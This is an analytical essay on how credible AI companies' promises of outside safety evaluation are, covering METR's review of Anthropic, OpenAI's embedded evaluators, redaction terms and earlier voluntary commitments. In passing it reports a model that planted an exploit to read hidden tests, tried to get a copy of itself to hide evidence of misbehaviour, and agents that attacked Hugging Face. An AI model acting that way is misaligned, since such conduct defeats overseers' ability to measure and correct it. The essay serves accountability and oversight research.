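Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That factor matters because the company's own policy includes a threshold based on it. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI's work on AI research could plausibly explain the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

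METR set out to measure how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training progress, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

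METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. As Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

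Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it made the company seem further from the threshold than its own figures suggested. Nobody could have discovered this from the public report. Evaluators can find such discrepancies when they have access to a company's internal documents.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, wrote on X that he shared many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds. In the filing for its share sale that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

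Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks later, which made the timing very bad for a company worried about publicity, but Nolan (2026) called the sale a "blockbuster" in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Without METR's report, the shares might have sold for more or for less. Investors may value a company more if it improves its products twice as fast, even if the same news frightens safety researchers.

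In the earlier example, a bad finding deters a careless developer from promising only if it costs more than 30, or one and a half times the value of a reputation for care. Nothing visible suggests that either of METR's findings cost Anthropic that much. But METR agreed in its May review that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and in its November review that the risk from the July models was low. A finding that a model was dangerous might cost a company far more, but these cases don't show how much.

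Some unfavourable findings are useful to the company that receives them. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its staff to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Any developer should prefer to learn of these from an evaluator before an attacker or a misbehaving agent finds them, so agreeing to this sort of test is weak evidence of how careful the developer is.

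### A finding that invites regulators

METR's November assessment also led some people in the field to call for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and then suggested that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report. A subpoena would single out Anthropic for having been open, whereas new rules would also apply to its competitors.

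Fear of regulation could still deter careless developers more than careful ones. Suppose a bad finding makes a law requiring testing and binding delay ten percentage points more likely, and the law would cover the developer's next ten releases. As in the earlier example, the law would cost a careful developer 7 per release and a careless one 32, or 70 and 320 over ten releases. The careless developer has a 60% chance of a bad finding, so inviting an evaluator has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.1 × 320, or about 19. The careful one has a 10% chance, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 70, or 0.7. With the fee of 2, the careless developer's expected cost is just over 21, slightly more than the 20 it would gain from being trusted.

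This result depends on one company's test affecting legislation. Ten percentage points is probably too high, since legislators also respond to accidents, elections and lobbying. A careless developer that thinks a law will pass anyway loses nothing more by letting evaluators in. A company that wants the law, as Amodei says Anthropic does, may welcome a finding that helps to pass it.

### Waiting for test results

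Evaluators need time to test a model, and the developer may need more time to fix the problems they find. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August. OpenAI could prepare the launch in the meantime, so the testing may not have delayed the release. If it did cause a delay, a careful company would have lost just as much time.

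A careless developer should take longer to fix problems, because it will usually have more of them. But METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August, six days before the launch. A company that learns of a serious fault that late will be tempted to release the model anyway. A binding delay would remove that choice, so it could separate careful companies from careless ones in practice, as it does in the example.

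METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a similar commitment as a common feature of companies' safety frameworks. The developer commits to stop deploying a model if a dangerous ability emerges before the right safeguards are ready. The paper lists outside oversight as a separate element. If the developer itself judges whether the ability has emerged and whether the safeguards are good enough, an outsider's finding need not stop deployment.

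In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says only that it aims to have outsiders review its risk reports. It could release a model before a review is finished and still meet that aim. METR's reviews of the sections on automated research in the February and August reports each came out more than two months after the report it covered.

It is unclear whether any developer has bound itself to hold back a model until an outside evaluator reports its findings or confirms that a problem is fixed, since such a rule might be in an unpublished agreement with the evaluator. No developer is widely known to have held back a release because of an outside finding, although a company could do so without telling anyone.

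Anthropic itself decided on the delays it announced on 30 November. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had paused the general release of new models because it found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were below the standard it wanted. It had also limited its employees' use of a new model while it did more testing and improved its monitoring. Amodei called the delays costly and said they could continue if the company wasn't satisfied by January. He described the decision to postpone training the next model as proactive and not prompted by a safety incident.

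These delays are some evidence that Anthropic is careful, particularly if it lost sales because of them. They are weaker evidence than a binding delay would be, because a company that chooses when to wait can choose times when waiting does it little harm. Outsiders still don't know whether Anthropic would hold back a model over a finding that it disputed.

Waiting may also cost a developer less than expected. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares jumped about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially because unconfirmed rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. But if investors reward a company for delaying, a careless competitor loses less by doing the same. In the earlier example, both developers made the promise when a delay cost only 10.

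Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A fixed wait applies whatever the tests show, so it delays careful and careless companies equally.

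annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter version that a legislature would set. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a minimum number of days had passed, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The fingerprint would make it difficult to test one version and use another.

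annawang also mentions that a wait could last until the developer met some condition. If an evaluator had to confirm that the developer had fixed every serious fault, a careless developer should expect to wait longer than a careful one, which a fixed number of days can't achieve.

Developers have an understandable reason to avoid this. An evaluator that was slow, understaffed or wrong could hold up a product worth billions of dollars. A second evaluator could settle disputes, or the rule could set a maximum wait. That wait would have to be long enough to deter a careless developer, who in the earlier example will accept any delay that costs less than 30.

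### When openness costs the careful company more

A careful developer may give its critics more to criticise. METR could criticise the wording of Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had run one and shared the questions. Anthropic had also published a claim about its acceleration, so METR could say that the claim understated it. A company that had done neither would have avoided both criticisms.

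The penalty depends on what listeners expect evaluators to find. If evaluators look closely enough, they might find some minor fault at 80% of careful developers and 95% of careless ones. A listener who knew this and heard about a minor fault would lower their confidence that the developer was careful only slightly, from 50% to 46%. But a listener who mistook it for one of the serious problems in the earlier example, which testing finds at 10% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones, would lower that confidence to 14%. If most customers and journalists react like that, a careful developer has good reason to keep evaluators out.

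Governments have a similar problem when they try to show that they mean no harm. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares this with the easier task of showing that they are willing to fight. A determined state can often find a signal that would hurt only a bluffing state. A peaceful state usually has to make itself more vulnerable, for instance by giving up some of its defences. Even peaceful governments are therefore reluctant to send reassuring signals, so a hostile government that sends none doesn't stand out.

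A developer that promises outside testing is also trying to reassure people, and it has to expose its secrets and mistakes to do so. If that exposure added 15 to the careful developer's expected cost under a binding delay, the total would rise from 7 to 22, and it would no longer make the promise. If half of all careful developers kept quiet for this reason, a listener should put the chance that a silent developer was careful at 33%. Without the extra cost, a listener could have concluded that any silent developer was careless.

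Yoder argues that a rising power has reason to cooperate while others can still constrain it, so its good behaviour may not last once it is stronger. An AI company could likewise welcome evaluators while it needs investors and fears new laws, then lose interest later. Listeners should therefore give more weight to access that continues after the company's position has improved.

Outside testing can be informative even when it hurts a careful company, because in Yoder's account a signal's credibility depends on how much it would hurt a dishonest sender.

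Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's openness has hurt it, but that evidence has other explanations. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. METR's assessment probably gave these critics useful material. But the protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and several researchers had already broken with Anthropic, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards doing this. They might have been just as angry if METR had never been inside the company.

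Giving evaluators less access doesn't prevent criticism either. In November, when OpenAI announced its own programme for embedded evaluators, safety researchers told NPR that the access was much narrower than the company had promised.

Evaluators can reduce the penalty for openness by treating missing evidence as a fault, so that a careless developer can't improve its results by keeping fewer records. In its review of the February report, METR asked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. By that standard, a company with no evidence should do worse than one with a flawed survey. METR also listed evidence it would have liked Anthropic to report, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently the company's methods used computing power over time. A careless developer could still turn the evaluators away, which would damage its reputation only if people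 found out.

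## Whether outsiders can see that the promise was kept

The penalty for breaking a promise deters a developer only if someone notices the breach. In the earlier example, a loss of 40 was enough to stop a careless developer from promising to delay flawed models, but that assumed outsiders noticed every breach. If they noticed only half, the developer's average loss from promising would be 14 instead of 26. That is less than the 20 it gains from being trusted, so it would make the promise. Outsiders would have to notice more than three in four breaches to deter it from promising.

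Whether outsiders can see that a company kept its promise depends on terms that rarely get press coverage, such as which employees an evaluator may talk to and what the company may cut from the evaluator's report. Those terms changed a great deal between October 2025 and November 2026.

### From reading a report to working in the building

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic decided which claims to make, and METR judged whether they held up. METR warned that its practices at the time "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Readers could therefore rely on the review only if they already thought Anthropic was being honest with METR.

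METR had more control over the questions in its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies answered a questionnaire. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, from backlist, collects METR's own description of the terms. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public evidence could go into the public report, but they had no editorial control over the public report itself.

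Tests of a single model could still come with much tighter terms. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

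Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). For the November assessment, METR also interviewed Anthropic employees.

OpenAI published principles for third-party assessments in September and named its first embedded evaluators on 16 November. They are Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for agreeing the scope, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Outsiders can check little about a general principle until a company names an evaluator and agrees terms with it, so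 the agreements with evaluators matter more than the principles.

Apollo Research gives its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in a thread. Mowshowitz quotes that thread, along with OpenAI's plans for Goodfire and METR, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the four agreements.

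| Agreement | What the evaluators can see | Who sets the questions | What they produce, and the limits | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage | Anthropic, through the claims it makes | A review of those claims | METR's donors |
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and other private evidence | METR | A joint public report, with only the private evidence that the companies approve | METR's donors |
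| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Almost everything Anthropic's risk assessors can see | METR, though Anthropic can refuse requests | Public assessments that Anthropic can redact but not veto | METR's donors |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Apollo and OpenAI, using four claims that Apollo had proposed | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
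| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | The agreed aim is to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published | Looks like contract work, in Mowshowitz's view |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | METR, within that run | An assessment of misaligned behaviour, and probably another of OpenAI's monitoring | METR's donors |
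| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Transluce, but OpenAI decides on any extra access | A public report on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing power and equipment |

The plans for METR's work at OpenAI were the least settled. OpenAI wrote that it "intended" to conduct the assessments and had only "preliminarily agreed" to the one on monitoring. If the second assessment never happens, it will be hard to say that OpenAI broke a promise.

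### A named evaluator can contradict the company

If a company says only that "independent experts" tested its model, outsiders don't know whom to ask. Once it names an evaluator, they can ask the evaluator what it did, and the evaluator risks its own reputation if it lets a false description stand.

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce had not yet started work when it published its announcement on 13 November, three days before OpenAI's. In it, Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to what Altman had promised, so OpenAI could hardly have used Transluce's name to suggest that it had given employee-like access.

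Outsiders can see whether a company kept its promise only if the evaluator is free to speak. METR was not free to do so in its early pilots, which were confidential. Apollo regards the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Even if OpenAI keeps some evidence secret, Apollo can tell readers that it is missing.

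Transluce has gone further by promising to report which extra access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still decline requests, but outsiders would learn that it had.

The White House accord requires an external auditor but doesn't name one. Until the companies name their auditors, outsiders can't check what those auditors are allowed to see.

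### When an employee tells an evaluator something

People who work on a model often know about problems that nobody has written down. But an evaluator who repeats what they say could publish gossip, a misunderstanding or a trade secret. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI addresses this risk. In the thread Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo explains that it can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently.

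Suppose an engineer mentions that a system for catching misbehaving AI agents was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's records. If it found one, it could rely on that evidence instead of the conversation. If no records survived, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo still could not publish the engineer's claim, but it could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

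Outsiders can learn much more about a developer if Apollo has the right to report a refusal. Suppose a careful developer refuses one request in five, perhaps to protect a trade secret, and a careless one refuses three in five. An outsider who is 50% confident that a developer is careful should lower that to 25% after hearing about a refusal. If Apollo had to keep the refusal secret, the outsider would stay at 50%. A developer could weaken this evidence by refusing every request as a matter of policy, but Apollo could report that too.

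Still, a reader who learns that OpenAI refused an attestation may not learn what the employee said. The refusal could concern a serious failure or a minor detail that OpenAI's lawyers preferred not to confirm, and the reader can judge which only from Apollo's explanation of how the refusal affected the conclusions.

Critics have focused on evaluators' conversations with employees. OpenAI has pre-approved certain employees to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation, NPR reported. An employee with bad news about a manager's decision would therefore have good reason not to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these interviews matter because employees can point out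 what an evaluator has missed.

Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This makes the attestation rule more restrictive. Old messages might have let Apollo confirm the engineer's story without OpenAI's help. They might also show that employees raised a concern months before the company acted on it, which technical records might not reveal.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

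The point about standards is fair, and Anthropic had made much the same point in September, when it noted that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep outsiders off Slack, where employees discuss their health, pay and colleagues. But neither reason explains why OpenAI needs to know which employee wants to talk. An evaluator could promise the employee confidentiality and still follow the rule on attestation before publishing anything.

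### Redactions and the reasons for them

On paper, Apollo has better protection against redaction than METR. Anthropic can redact any non-public information from METR's reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

The difference may be smaller in practice, because the same evidence can be both confidential and embarrassing. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence of how AI was speeding up its research, on commercial grounds. That evidence would be useful to a competitor, but it would also show how close Anthropic was to its own warning threshold, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more. A company bound by Apollo's terms could have asked for many of the same redactions and given the same reason.

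The ban on redacting unfavourable findings helps where a company has no plausible claim to confidentiality. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitoring missed half the subversion attempts in a test. OpenAI might reasonably withhold the method, since a model could learn from a published description how to avoid detection. But OpenAI would find it much harder to justify keeping the overall conclusion secret.

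Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions by describing what the company removed. METR did this in its November assessment, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information. These descriptions tell readers what kind of evidence is missing, so they can press Anthropic for more. Otherwise, readers would see only a shorter report and not know that anything had been removed.

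Apollo's and Transluce's statements both use the word "request" for OpenAI's redactions, which leaves it unclear who would win a dispute. Transluce can take disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If necessary, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, so at least some people who don't run OpenAI day to day will see the parts withheld from the public.

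Another restriction on Transluce looks more serious than the redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. If it found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users, it could tell the committee but not the public, so a public report that mentioned no problems would give readers no assurance about internal models. Something could well go wrong during internal use, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside an evaluation at OpenAI.

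### When silence means something

A duty to publish helps outsiders most when a company would prefer the evaluator to say nothing. Apollo has said publicly that it will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and another on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. If only the first appears, people will ask what happened to the second, which they would have no reason to do if Apollo had never mentioned publication.

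Outsiders need a deadline to tell whether the promise was kept. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks from early December, so people will know roughly when to expect reports. But an evaluator needs time to write, and OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, such a period usually gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, which can be sensible if publishing early would help an attacker. Without a maximum period, though, a company could delay an unfavorable report by fixing the flaw slowly, and outsiders couldn't tell a long delay from a broken promise.

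Publishing one headline number isn't enough to show outsiders that the promise was kept either. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task, it put an exploit in its submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

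METR estimated about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to more than 11,000. METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. A company that could publish whichever figure it liked could truthfully claim that METR had tested the model, but readers would badly misunderstand the result.

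METR could explain all this because OpenAI approved its account. It also reported that OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took the company's willingness to detect and share such behaviour as a good sign, which suggests that disclosing an unfavourable fact can sometimes help a developer. But METR added that future models might simply get better at evading detection, and that outsiders can't rule this out by testing a model just before release. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do that.

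### What nobody examined

Apollo Research had published the questions for its pilot before OpenAI announced their agreement. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), dated 1 October, lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue. They concern whether a model ever tries to undermine the people and systems meant to control it. OpenAI's list in November was nearly the same, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked easy questions for Apollo.

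In October, Apollo's last claim was that subversive reasoning "would be detected". In November, OpenAI's version was that it would be "detectable". A developer could satisfy the November wording without having anyone read the model's reasoning. However, the change may be only an editor's preference, and Apollo will also examine OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Even when outside testers have a precise question to answer, they may leave much of the evidence unchecked. Apollo will assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose those models had worked through a million sessions and Apollo could check 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If it found no subversion, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all sessions, or 3,000, involved it. OpenAI could instead run an automated monitor over every session, but then the answer would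 depend on how well the monitor recognises subversion.

A statement of scope lets readers see these limits. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to look for within that run, but OpenAI's announcement makes clear that the assessment excludes other runs. If METR finds nothing wrong and OpenAI later says that METR has checked "our training", anyone can point out that METR checked only one run. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. This should make the limits on its work easier to compare with those of other evaluators that use the standard.

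On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on access might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users. The article attributes this warning to researchers at Nightingale in its summary and to Apollo in its opening. Apollo's announcement doesn't include the warning. It describes "scoped rules of access" from the start, and Apollo has promised to list any questions it couldn't assess.

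If Apollo does not reach a definite answer, its reports should at least make that clear, and readers should then treat the claim as unproven. OpenAI would have kept its promise to let Apollo in, but without giving it enough access to do what people expected. Someone who heard only that the pilot had finished might not realize this.

### Whether the evaluator can afford to be honest

These rights matter only if the evaluator is willing to use them. Suppose an evaluator wants to keep a developer's goodwill and quietly drops half of its bad findings. It would report a serious problem at only 5% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones, instead of the 10% and 60% in the earlier example. A clean report would then raise a listener's confidence that the developer was careful from 50% to 58%, compared with 69% for an honest evaluator. A bad report would be just as informative as before, because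 it would still be six times as likely to come from a careless developer as from a careful one.

METR has the clearest rules on money. It is funded by donations, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it aims to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI will pay for the computing power and provide devices and a workspace.

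Evaluators can become dependent on a company through social ties as well as money. Gyges points out that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. He argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally count as conflicted, and that METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if held to the same standard. That may be right, but AI safety is a small field, and excluding everyone with friends at a leading developer might also exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Until the field is larger, a company could ask evaluators from different social circles to examine the same evidence.

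Transluce employees also need OpenAI's approval to join the pilot. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before giving outsiders access to unreleased models. But it could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce has promised to report when OpenAI refuses it access to information, and it would be useful if it also reported when OpenAI rejects its staff.

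Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. It will use its own platform to study OpenAI's models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more directly than a public report would. But a business that might sell itself or more of its services to OpenAI has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Outsiders should treat Goodfire's findings much as they would OpenAI's own research.

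Commercial ties complicate Anthropic's programme too. In October, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Anthropic's partner Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with leading developers, even if it owns no shares in Anthropic. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing any one AI partner, but the team that negotiates with Anthropic might consider that loss more serious.

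Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several research projects. Its long familiarity with OpenAI's methods should help it find problems, but Apollo could also be reluctant to end a productive relationship. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and would have another conflict of interest to disclose if OpenAI or a competitor bought it.

A second evaluator could repeat the work to guard against leniency and honest mistakes. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Few people have the access needed to repeat a test on an unreleased model, but a developer could let another evaluator rerun a sample of the tests without telling the first evaluator which ones.

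### Two wordings of the same promise

Suppose a developer decides to let METR in and has to announce it. It might write:

> We welcome independent scrutiny and will give leading outside experts appropriate access to our models and safety practices. We will share what we learn wherever possible.

The developer could keep this promise by giving a friendly professor access for an afternoon. Nobody could prove that the access was inappropriate or that the developer could have shared more, so a careless developer could make the same promise without changing its plans.

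The same developer could instead name the evaluator and set dates. It would still be free to ignore METR's findings, since this is a promise about testing and not about delaying a release. But METR could say publicly if the access fell short, and anyone with a calendar could notice a missing report:

> From 1 March 2027, six METR employees will have the same access as our own risk team to every model we train or use, released or not. They may speak privately to any employee and will choose what to investigate. By 30 September, METR will publish its conclusions, including unfavourable ones, and list every request we refused. We may remove trade secrets and information that would help an attacker, but METR may describe what we removed and how it affects the conclusions. We will not pay METR. If either of us ends the arrangement early, METR may announce it that day and explain why.

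## How earlier promises were kept, and what breaking them cost

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised testing by independent experts but named none. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July version applied only to models more powerful than any that existed at the time, so a company that never released such a model didn't have to arrange any testing. In September the White House changed this to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

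Wang and colleagues checked what 16 companies had done about these promises. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

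The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The average for red-teaming was lower, at 35%. Seven companies had documented red-teaming by their own staff and eight by outsiders, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in July 2023, got no credit for outside red-teaming.

A zero may mean only that the company published no evidence, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. Some of the red-teaming zeros seem to be of this kind. Cohere and Stability AI got credit for outside red-teaming but not for internal red-teaming, and it would be odd to hire people to attack a model that nobody on staff had tried to attack. Suppose 70% of companies that arrange outside tests publish proof of it. Since eight companies published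 proof, about 11 would have arranged tests, and about three of the eight zeros would be wrong.

Some scores were too generous. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got full credit. All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway.

The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already came closer to the commitments. If so, outsiders could learn something about a company from its early signing, but signing didn't make the company more careful.

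### Access for the UK institute

In June 2023, Morrison reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models. That November, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that governments and leading companies would test new models together before release. No text of this agreement seems to have been published, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or how early testers should get access.

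In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, relying on Politico's reporting, said in a newsletter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share their models with the UK institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. The institute's *Fourth progress report* was milder, saying that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts can be true, because one early test is what we would expect if one company had cooperated, and "engagement" could include months of negotiation over access.

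*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the institute had tested 16 models in a year by November 2024, one of them from OpenAI. That number doesn't show how many companies kept the promise, because the institute also tested models that were already public.

In 2025 critics turned to Google DeepMind, which had come out best the year before. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety testing. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter in which 60 British lawmakers said that releasing the model this way set a dangerous precedent. TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reported that the UK institute had not had access to the model before release. A company spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind had shared the model with the institute, presumably after the release.

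The lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul in 2024. Those commitments allow exceptions to openness, but in the wording that Belfield quotes, anything too sensitive to publish should still go to "trusted actors", including the company's home government. That wording sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its results weeks after a launch can argue that it kept its word. Google could also point out that its home government is the US government. Even so, the lawmakers' complaint seems to me a fair reading of what the promise was for.

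### Deadlines, thresholds and disputed wording

xAI had less room to argue, because it had missed a date. Companies that signed in Seoul were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that xAI's draft that month consisted largely of placeholders and that a fuller version came six months late. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies and is strongly critical of the companies.

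The fuller version included a rule that anyone could check, which was that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it works on its own, as coding models often do.

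Neither lapse seems to have stopped governments from dealing with xAI. The company has since agreed to let the US government test its models and signed the White House accord.

Google's case in February 2026 depended on what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the older model's evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the launch was safe.

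A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google did run the extra evaluations, the public's complaint is about missing documentation. Outsiders can't tell whether it ran them, which is the problem with letting a developer decide when its own promise applies.

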